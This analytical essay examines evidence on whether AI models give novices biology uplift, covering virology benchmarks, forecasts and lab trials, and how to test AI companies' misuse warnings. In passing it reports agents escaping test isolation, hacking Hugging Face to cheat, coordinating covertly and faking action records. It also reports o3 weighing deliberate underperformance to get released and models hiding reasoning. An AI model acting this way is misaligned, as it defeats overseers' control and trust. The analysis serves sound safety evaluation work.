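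## Does a more capable model make more people dangerous?

In April 2025, some of the people behind a new virology test argued in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* that publicly available models had raised the risk of a biological attack "by orders of magnitude". They reasoned that only a few hundred people come from the top virology programmes and none has felt inclined to start a pandemic, but that somebody is much more likely to try if models give the same skills to hundreds of millions of people.

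The claim that a more capable model makes more people dangerous assumes that a person who can consult an expert model can do roughly what an expert can do. Two forecasting studies and a laboratory trial bear on that assumption. Models matched the best virologists on the written test years earlier than forecasters had predicted, but forecasters then greatly overestimated how much such models would help beginners in a real laboratory.

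### A test that models passed early

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 multiple-choice questions, developed with 57 virologists, about problems that arise in laboratory work. Many include images, and the virologists tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer must identify all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

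This is another all-or-nothing score, so it exaggerates differences in skill. Suppose every question has six statements. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will get about 22% of the questions right (0.78⁶), and someone who is right 91% of the time will get about 57%. So the best models may be well ahead of the experts without knowing two or three times as much.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median respondent expected AI to reach that level after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. But OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025, when the institute and SecureBio, the non-profit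 that developed the test, compared AI with the virologists.

One reason for the error may be that human experts are closer together in skill than they think. AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, outperformed 53% of the virologists, and that o3 outperformed 95% of them less than a year later. If skill among virologists follows a bell curve, this is a gain of about 1.6 standard deviations. A person might need a whole career to improve that much, so an expert could easily expect AI to need years. A computer can also check the answers, as it can in programming, which makes training easier.

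In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. In a second survey, begun after o3 had done so, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the figure. Forecasters may have found a model passing the test less alarming once it had happened than when it seemed years away. The second survey also had different participants, who may simply have worried less.

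### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested how useful these models are in practice in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

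Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus not known to cause disease. Together, these tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

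Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The models do seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also finished it about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four tasks.

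After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers had not planned this analysis. The result is therefore weak evidence that models helped a little, and somewhat better evidence that they didn't triple a novice's chances.

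The trial was too small to support a firmer conclusion, because its planners had expected about 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them. Only 6.6% succeeded without models. If models truly raised that rate to about 12%, a trial this size would find a statistically significant difference only 36% of the time. It would miss an increase to about 17% roughly a quarter of the time.

### Who expected what

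Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives the median predictions.

| | Complete the core tasks with the internet only | Complete them with models as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
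| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few novices succeeded that it is hard to compare the two groups, but the result is strong evidence against the forecasts for people with models. If each of the 77 had a 27% chance of success, the probability that four or fewer would succeed would be about one in a million. If each had the 16% chance that the superforecasters predicted, the probability would still be only about 0.4%.

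The virologists made the worst predictions despite knowing the work best, though there were only 17 of them. Their largest mistake was overestimating how many novices would succeed without a model, which they put at 30%, perhaps because people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how many ways a beginner can ruin it. They expected models to raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double.

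### Why a good test score may not help a beginner

In a written test, an expert has already noticed the problem, described it in the right words and left out whatever doesn't matter. A novice in a laboratory has to do all this before the model can help, and then judge whether its answer is right. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A virologist might have caught many of these errors.

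Zhang and colleagues found much greater uplift when the whole task took place on a computer. They gave biology novices eight sets of difficult questions and design problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. Only ten people did the written tests, and participants knew whether they had a model, but the effect is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain fully.

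Yet models working alone often did better than novices who were using them. Novices can copy a model's answer on a written test, but in a laboratory they still have to do the work, and the model's advice may not even reach them. Two-fifths of the Active Site participants with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can show a model things that a beginner doesn't know how to describe. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique should look like.

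More practice with AI might have helped, since participants had only four hours of training in using it. Luca Righetti, another of the trial's authors, writes for METR (2026) that trials could underestimate real-world risk for this reason, and because outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. However, participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the cell task, so practice alone may not be enough.

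Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack. Participants didn't need to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or hide from anyone, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But a plotter could keep trying for longer than eight weeks. These differences greatly affect estimates of how many people could carry out an attack. It is less clear whether they would make the effect of AI larger or smaller.

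### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Some people thought the result confirmed that attackers lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises. Others thought mid-2025 models were not good enough. The DNA task seemed to support the first explanation. Of the 60 participants with models who requested materials, 56 asked for the right ones, but only 12 of those finished the task, and the other 44 apparently failed in the lab.

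In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces of DNA, and another four used the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21%.

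Choosing the DNA requires no manual skill, and a model with enough information could have chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave bad advice. They add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

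That is probably too optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Even among them, 17 out of 29 failed, so practical skill was still a serious obstacle. The analysis also covers only one of the three core tasks. SecureBio, which did the analysis with RAND, is not neutral in this dispute. Nine days earlier, its scientists had argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. But the main figures come from the participants' own notebooks, and those figures show that the original result was a poor measure of tacit knowledge.

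How suddenly the danger might arrive depends on whether novices are held back more by bad advice or by a lack of hands-on skill. Hands-on skill improves slowly, one person at a time, whereas a new model can correct the same bad advice for all its users on the day it comes out. If advice was the main obstacle, uplift could rise quickly even if novices' hands-on skill stayed the same.

### How much the trial changed the risk forecasts

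Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters, now knowing the result of the trial, estimated again the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also agreed with one another much more than before, but they had seen each other's estimates as well as the result.

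A small change was reasonable, because "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, and skilled attackers don't need the help that novices do. Parry and colleagues also asked what the results of a future trial would imply. The median risk was 0.3% if about 5% of novices with models completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These answers lie close to a straight line, which implies a risk of about 0.2% even if no novice could complete the tasks.

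The median forecaster expected 7% of the group with models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a range that seems too narrow given how wrong the same people had just been. They may have corrected too far. If 25% succeeded, they would have made a second large mistake, this time the more dangerous one of forecasting too low.

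The earlier study suggests that governments and companies could greatly reduce the risk. The median expert thought it would reach 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but would fall back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to check orders and customers. These are opinions about hypothetical scenarios, but they show that even people who took the danger seriously did not think it depended on models alone.

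### Trials with newer models

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., July 2026) reports a large study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks but did no laboratory work. Most participants had to have taken at least one college course in the relevant science. Some had a model's help from the start, some had only a search engine, and some began with the search engine and revised their plans with the model's help a day later. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

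The researchers required an effect to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and they confirmed one only for radiological attacks. In the other three areas, some plans written with the model's help contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers could not confirm that the model was the reason. They tested the model before its release, so the results don't describe what the public can get from it.

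Gupta and colleagues contrast their study with one by RAND, which asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with models from the summer of 2023 and some without. RAND found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. Models have become much better in the three years since, but they still have not given people a clear and general advantage in planning, at least people with little training.

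Scores on written tests remain high. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) ranks the new model Beam among the best on the text-only questions of the virology test, on which experts scored 21.1%. It cautions that the test measures knowledge of virology, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

Such tests have also become less informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal anything new about models. Recent gains are mostly in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk. The only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so these gains make it more urgent to repeat the trial.

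Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If so, the first people AI makes dangerous will be scientists who already have good laboratory habits but know little about viruses. There are far fewer of them than novices, so the danger would spread less widely than the argument about hundreds of millions of people implies.

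### What companies have caught people doing

Trials measure what people could do with AI, and AI companies also report actual attempts at misuse. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. It said they very likely belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002.

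It is unclear how much the case proves, because the account comes from Anthropic, and a company can see what users ask its model to do but not everything they do elsewhere. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much of the work the model did, or whether the hackers would have managed without it.

Even if every detail is right, the campaign is poor evidence that AI makes more people dangerous. A state-sponsored group could presumably break into foreign networks without AI, and AI probably let it attack more targets with fewer staff. The added harm is real, but it comes from people who were already dangerous. A similar campaign by a gang that had never managed a serious break-in would be much better evidence that the number of capable attackers had grown.

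In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. "Could have led" describes the research rather than the aim of the person doing it, and an innocent request may look much the same as a malicious one. The reports of biological research are therefore better evidence that people ask for sensitive help than that they intend to build a weapon.

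A blocked request doesn't show that the model's answer would have worked. The number of blocked requests could rise because more people are trying to misuse the model, more people use AI for biology, or the company has started searching more thoroughly. The count would exclude people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Companies could make their reports more informative by stating what the user already seemed able to do, where they were stuck, and whether the model could have got them past that point. They could publish this in broad categories that wouldn't help an attacker.

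### A trial with correct instructions

The most useful next trial would repeat Active Site's harmless tasks with four groups of novices, all with internet access. The first group would have only the internet, the second would also have mid-2025 models, and the third would have the newest models. The fourth would have no model but would receive written instructions checked by specialists. Active Site's trial had no group like the fourth, so it could not separate bad advice from a lack of practical skill. The group with mid-2025 models would show whether any improvement came from better models or from people getting better at using them.

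In his piece for METR, Righetti proposes that researchers run such trials about every six months. The three positions on misuse predict different results over several rounds.

| Position | Success with the newest models | Success with correct instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Danger arrives suddenly | Close to internet only for some time, then far higher within a round or two | Well above internet only |
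| Danger arrives gradually | A little higher in each round, after more people complete the early steps | Well above internet only |
| Attackers lack practical skill more than capability | Close to internet only in every round | Hardly above internet only |

The newest models might also help people more than the correct instructions do. If so, they would have begun to replace the kind of visiting colleague that the Soviet anthrax factory needed, which would be the strongest evidence yet against the argument from tacit knowledge.

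Such a trial would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 25% if its groups were as large as Active Site's. It would need about 320 people in each group, or nearly 1,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The original trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti says most of the cost was fixed and skilled staff are harder to find than money. A cheaper compromise would be to keep the groups small and score partial progress by rules set in advance. This scoring would reveal smaller gains before many people complete the whole sequence.

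A parallel trial should recruit scientists from neighbouring fields and give them a harder but equally harmless task. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much more difficult, because experts are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight. He wants researchers to start pilot studies now, since the methods will take several attempts to get right.

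## Why a warning of near-term misuse is hard to check

Regular trials would help show whether AI makes more people dangerous. But a trial can count against a public warning only if the speaker made a claim that a trial can test. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave two warnings in 2026, one of which is easier to test this way than the other.

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and that "biological risks may soon follow". He gave no date and didn't say whether he meant a model that could help someone make a weapon, an attempt to make one, or an attack.

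On 12 September 2026 he published a more specific warning. He worried that in six to 12 months a swarm, a large group of AI agents working together, could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Six to 12 months from the warning is March to September 2027.

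This warning concerns misaligned agents rather than misuse. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 prompted it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the system that isolated them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

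Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with "a similar level of misalignment" could have done catastrophic damage, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he listed misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism as a separate risk. A botnet that criminals built with AI would therefore not fulfill his September warning, although many people would probably think it did.

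### Words that fit any outcome

Nothing that happens can prove the June warning wrong, because "soon" sets no date and "may" allows for the possibility that a biological attack never happens. The warning would still stand if 2030 arrived without one. The September warning has a deadline, but Amodei said only that he worried a swarm could be capable of a takeover. A swarm could have that capability and never use it, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if 2027 passed without a takeover.

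A warning with a deadline is still hard to check if the outcome is vague. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* that Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, said in September that he expected AI capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. Some people already find them scary and others never will, so they would disagree about whether his prediction had come true.

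Amodei used the phrase "substantial risk" before the US Senate in 2023, which does not specify a probability. Forecasters often grade a prediction with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.36 and 0.16. A speaker who said only "substantial" can claim afterwards to have meant whichever probability scores better.

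Even when a warning includes a probability, one outcome is weak evidence of whether that probability was right. A good forecaster who gives ten separate warnings, each with a probability of 20%, should expect about eight of them not to come true, though people might call this a terrible record.

How to check a warning also depends on whether it is about what AI can do or what people will do with it. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, separate three questions: whether a system can do a harmful task at all, how well it does the task compared with other tools, and whether anyone uses it that way. They cite a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Politicians and journalists took notice, but the exercise hadn't compared the chatbots with a search engine.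 The results addressed only the first question and did not show that chatbots made an attack more likely.

### Warnings that come with a condition

A speaker may warn that harm will occur unless people take precautions. If people then take them and nothing happens, the speaker can say the precautions worked, and critics can say the danger never existed.

The September warning already has this problem. In Amodei's sentence, the condition about "necessary guardrails" applies to the damage growing further after the swarm becomes capable of a takeover. But the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) presents the entire warning as what could happen if the industry doesn't slow down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours that companies needed to pace their progress. If they do, whether the warning was right will depend in September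 2027 on which of the two readings is used.

Effective precautions make it harder to learn from a year without a disaster whether they were needed. Suppose believers put the chance of a disaster this year at 30% without precautions, and sceptics put it at 3%. Without precautions, a year with no disaster is 0.97/0.70, or about 1.4, times as probable on the sceptics' view as on the believers'. If precautions cut the risk to a tenth, the two sides expect 3% and 0.3%, and the ratio falls to 0.997/0.97, or about 1.03, so a year with no disaster is very weak evidence about which side is right.

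Testers can avoid this problem by removing the safeguards inside a sealed test. This checks the claim about ability directly, but the Hugging Face incident began with such a test, so excellent containment is needed.

Open-weight models offer a rougher check. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, says some malicious users switched to open models after Claude's safeguards got in their way (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). Once an open-weight model has the ability the warning was about, attackers can use it without the developer's safeguards. If they still don't cause the predicted harm, those safeguards can't be the reason. But this wouldn't prove the warning wrong, because defenders may have improved in the meantime.

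### How little a quiet year proves

The worst forms of misuse are also the rarest, which makes experience a slow teacher. Take two estimates of the annual risk that people will cause a major epidemic: 0.3% and 1.5%, the figures from the expert survey described earlier. The likelihood ratio shows how much more probable a piece of evidence is on one estimate than on the other. For one year without such an epidemic, it is

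(1 − 0.003)/(1 − 0.015) = 0.997/0.985 ≈ 1.012

in favour of the lower estimate. If the years are independent, each quiet year multiplies the ratio by the same amount. The number of quiet years needed to reach a factor of ten is therefore

n = ln 10/ln(0.997/0.985) ≈ 2.303/0.0121 ≈ 190

A single epidemic has a much larger effect, because it is 0.015/0.003 = 5 times as probable on the higher estimate.

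| Years without an epidemic | Probability if the risk is 0.3% | Probability if the risk is 1.5% | Ratio in favour of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.012 |
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 1.13 |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 1.8 |
| 190 | 57% | 6% | 10 |

Someone who initially thinks the two estimates are equally likely should give the lower one a probability of 50.3% after one year without an epidemic and 53% after ten. If an epidemic occurs in the first year, they should instead give the higher estimate a probability of 83%. It would then take about 133 quiet years to cancel the effect of that epidemic.

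The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant for 190 years, which it won't. New models come out every few months, so people will have replaced both estimates long before they have enough evidence to tell which was more accurate. The factor of five is also optimistic, because it assumes that investigators can tell what caused the epidemic. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. Even if investigators knew that somebody had released a pathogen on purpose, they would still need to find out whether AI had helped.

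The two estimates could be tested sooner against more common events. Suppose a smaller type of incident is a hundred times as frequent as the epidemic, so that the estimates imply an average of 0.3 and 1.5 incidents a year. If incidents occur independently, the probability of a year without any is exp(−0.3) on the lower estimate and exp(−1.5) on the higher, a ratio of exp(1.2), or about 3.3. Two such years would favor the lower estimate by a factor of more than ten.

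However, this works only if the number of smaller incidents rises and falls with the risk of the disaster. That is plausible for hacking, where small thefts and large attacks require the same skills, but doubtful for biological weapons.

### Whether the probabilities have a sound basis

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the starting figures, because they argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that probabilities of AI risk lack a sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI risks have neither a useful set of similar past events nor a precise model, so people rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the effects of the proposed policies are also very uncertain, so multiplying the two estimates gives governments little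 guidance.

Their argument is strongest for events with no precedent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Ma. There is no record of similar events that could show whether 10% is closer to the truth than 0.1%.

Misuse is somewhat easier to forecast because epidemics, laboratory accidents and terrorist attacks have happened before. They provide a historical record, though a thin one, of the risk that exists without AI. People are arguing about the risk that AI adds, which has no such record.

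Another reply is that governments rely on probabilities even when they don't state them, because a government that spends nothing on a safeguard is acting as if the risk were too low to justify the cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and halves the risk of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people. At an annual risk of 0.3%, it prevents 150 deaths a year on average, at about $67,000 each. At 1.5%, it prevents 750, at about $13,000 each. Rich countries often pay far more than either amount to prevent a death, so the government doesn't need to know which estimate is right. But if the true risk were a thousand times lower than 0.3%, each death prevented would cost about $67 million, and the safeguard would probably be a poor use of money. Rough probabilities are therefore much more useful when every estimate that people find credible leads to the same decision.

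Forecasters can also find out how good their judgement is by practising on questions that resolve quickly. Their record so far partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the experts were badly wrong about both the virology test and the laboratory trial. Such errors are a good reason to distrust the difference between 0.3% and 0.5%. Short-term questions are still worth asking, because nobody would have found the errors without them.

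### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Some of the best evidence about biological risk is dangerous to publish. Bengio and colleagues explain that a study of how AI helps people make weapons could break national security laws or international treaties, and that data on how governments use AI is often classified. Researchers therefore usually set harmless tasks, as Active Site did. A company may have a good reason to withhold the details behind a warning, but a company with weak evidence could give the same reason, and outsiders could not tell which case they were looking at.

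Companies also don't always report incidents promptly. In September 2026, outside researchers revealed that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had left roughly 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for programmers, sharing answers and ways to get around restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged this only after it became public, according to Franzen. Reuters then reported that in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in became known, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a widely used collection of software packages.

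The break-in also had an earlier warning sign. CSIS cites a timeline in which OpenAI's agents began using shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat weeks before the break-in. OpenAI discovered the coordination when it caused an outage. The company fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but the agents recreated their channel within days. Outsiders counting publicly known incidents in June would have missed all of this.

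These cases involve misaligned agents, whose activity at least leaves records on the developer's computers. People who misuse a model try to hide it, and those who run an open-weight model may leave the developer no records. Bengio and colleagues note that even after an attack is discovered, reports rarely allow confidence that AI made the difference.

A year with no reported incidents is weaker evidence if some incidents stay hidden. Suppose one person puts the probability of a serious incident this year at 60%, and another puts it at 10%. If every incident became public, a year with no reports would favour the second estimate by a factor of 0.90/0.40, or about 2.3. If only a third became public, the chance of a report would be 20% on the first estimate and about 3% on the second, so a year with no reports would favour the second by a factor of only about 1.2.

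The strongest models may also be ones that outsiders have never used. Business Standard reported on 26 November 2026 that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about whether their companies could safely release their most advanced models. Some were said to be far more capable than any public model, and some were said to have shown signs of concealing their reasoning. The newspaper was relaying an Axios report based on unnamed sources, so this is weak evidence about any particular model. Better evidence for the general point comes from OpenAI, which said that an internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody outside the company could have learned about that danger by testing its public models.

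This makes a warning hard to confirm or refute. A sceptic who finds the public version harmless may not have tested the model the warning is about, and an employee who has seen that model usually can't publish the results. Amodei and Altman have both promised to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, with permission to report incidents independently. This could help a great deal, provided the evaluators can publish their evidence as well as their conclusions.

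### Tests that miss what a model can do

Even testers with full access to a model can miss an ability if they use weak methods to elicit it. In one study that Goldstein and Sastry cite, researchers improved a model's performance by adding "Take a deep breath" to the request. Bengio and colleagues mention reports that outsiders added software to help some models work through a task, and got better hacking results than tests before release had shown. Goldstein and Sastry (Sastry worked at OpenAI) point out that companies may have the best methods for such tests but also have commercial reasons not to search too hard.

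A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test, and asked whether it should perform badly on purpose so that OpenAI would release it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. The agents in the Hugging Face incident faked some records of their own actions. If a model can do this, testers need evidence from outside the test, such as logs the model cannot access.

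Scores also stop being informative once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum. Epoch AI thinks this happened with one of Mythos Preview's hacking tests.

Test results can neither refute nor confirm a warning of misuse. A model can look less capable than it is because testers failed to draw out its full abilities, because it deliberately underperformed, or because models already score near the test's maximum. A model may also score well because its training data included the answers, and no laboratory test includes real attackers. Goldstein and Sastry note that to learn how Russia's Internet Research Agency, a propaganda operation, would use a new model, researchers would have to give the agency the model.

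### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers turn such uncertain results into decisions by assigning their models to risk levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the company's two levels, and Anthropic has used both safety levels and thresholds for particular weapons.

| Developer | Level or threshold | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm |
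| OpenAI | Critical | The model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) | Stricter protections for a model that has reached a danger threshold, or may have |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | The model could significantly help people make known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | The model could significantly help people make novel chemical or biological weapons |

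The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It requires such safeguards for a Critical model during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

A developer may apply a safety level without having shown that the model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold for that level, but could not rule out that further tests would find some. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5's reasoning version and ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence.

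This is a sensible safety policy, since waiting for proof could mean acting only after an attack. But it makes the announcement poor evidence that a forecast has come true. Suppose a company applies a level whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model has crossed the line. If its estimates are accurate, nine out of ten models that only just meet this standard will not have crossed the line. A company may even have to apply a level because its benchmarks are saturated. It can no longer use them to show that a model is safe, so it can't rule out danger even if the new model is hardly better than the old one.

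The exact words matter in OpenAI's statements about its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking skills. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity.

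Someone who had forecast a Critical model by the end of August would have been wrong by a day, but could easily have claimed success on 7 August. The final classification is better evidence than the first announcement, but it is still the developer's own judgement of what the model can do, and it doesn't show that anyone has used the model to cause harm.

### The two warnings, rewritten

Resolution criteria, which state in advance what would make a prediction true or false and by when, would prevent much of this confusion. The reaction to Amodei's September warning shows the need for them. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security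 professionals, added that a swarm needs expensive computing power, which someone has to supply and could cut off. But Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said swarms could do many billions of dollars in damage today by breaking into a few widely used software suppliers.

All three could be right. A swarm might do enormous damage while controlling only a tiny part of the internet. Amodei's supporters would then point to the losses, and his critics would point to the computers that still worked.

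The versions below separate ability from real events. The thresholds are suggestions, and Amodei might well choose others.

| | June: biological risks | September: a swarm of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | In a randomised trial with harmless organisms, at least 25% of novices using a new model without safeguards complete the core laboratory tasks, and at least twice the share of those with only the internet | In a sealed simulation of varied networks with active defenders, agents take over at least half the computers without human direction and keep them for 30 days |
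| Real event | A court or official inquiry finds that someone tried to make a biological weapon and that a model helped with a step they could not otherwise do | Agents acting against instructions control at least 10 million outside computers for 30 days, or do at least $200 billion in damage |
| Deadline | 30 June 2028 | 12 September 2027 |
| Who decides | Three specialists, whom Amodei and a critic choose together in advance | The same arrangement |
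| If nobody runs the test | The ability question is void | The ability question is void |

The June deadline is based on reading "soon" as two years, which is a guess, because only Amodei knows what he meant. In September he gave a window that opens in March 2027. A takeover before then should surely count in his favour, so only the end of the window matters. Ten million computers would be far short of the "entire internet". If Amodei meant that phrase literally, he should set a much higher number, and if he didn't, a lower one makes the claim clearer.

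He would then put a probability on each of the four outcomes. If he gave 50% to the swarm having the ability and 3% to a real takeover, for example, a year without a takeover would be very weak evidence against his forecast. A well-run test of the ability would give much stronger evidence about whether he was right. Critics such as Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who calls the malicious swarm "far-fetched", could publish their own probabilities for the same outcomes.

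Amodei has a reasonable argument against fixing such details too early. In a footnote to his June essay, he writes that a company following a rigid list of safety requirements is very likely to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter, while the list omits some of the largest risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own policies. Goldstein and Sastry give an older example. In the 1980s, US officials feared that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

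A terrorist might use a model to plan the time and place of an attack rather than to design the weapon, so the real-event question for June covers help with any step, not only the biology. If an unexpected kind of harm still falls outside the question, the judges should record it separately instead of stretching the question to fit.

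## How earlier warnings from AI companies turned out

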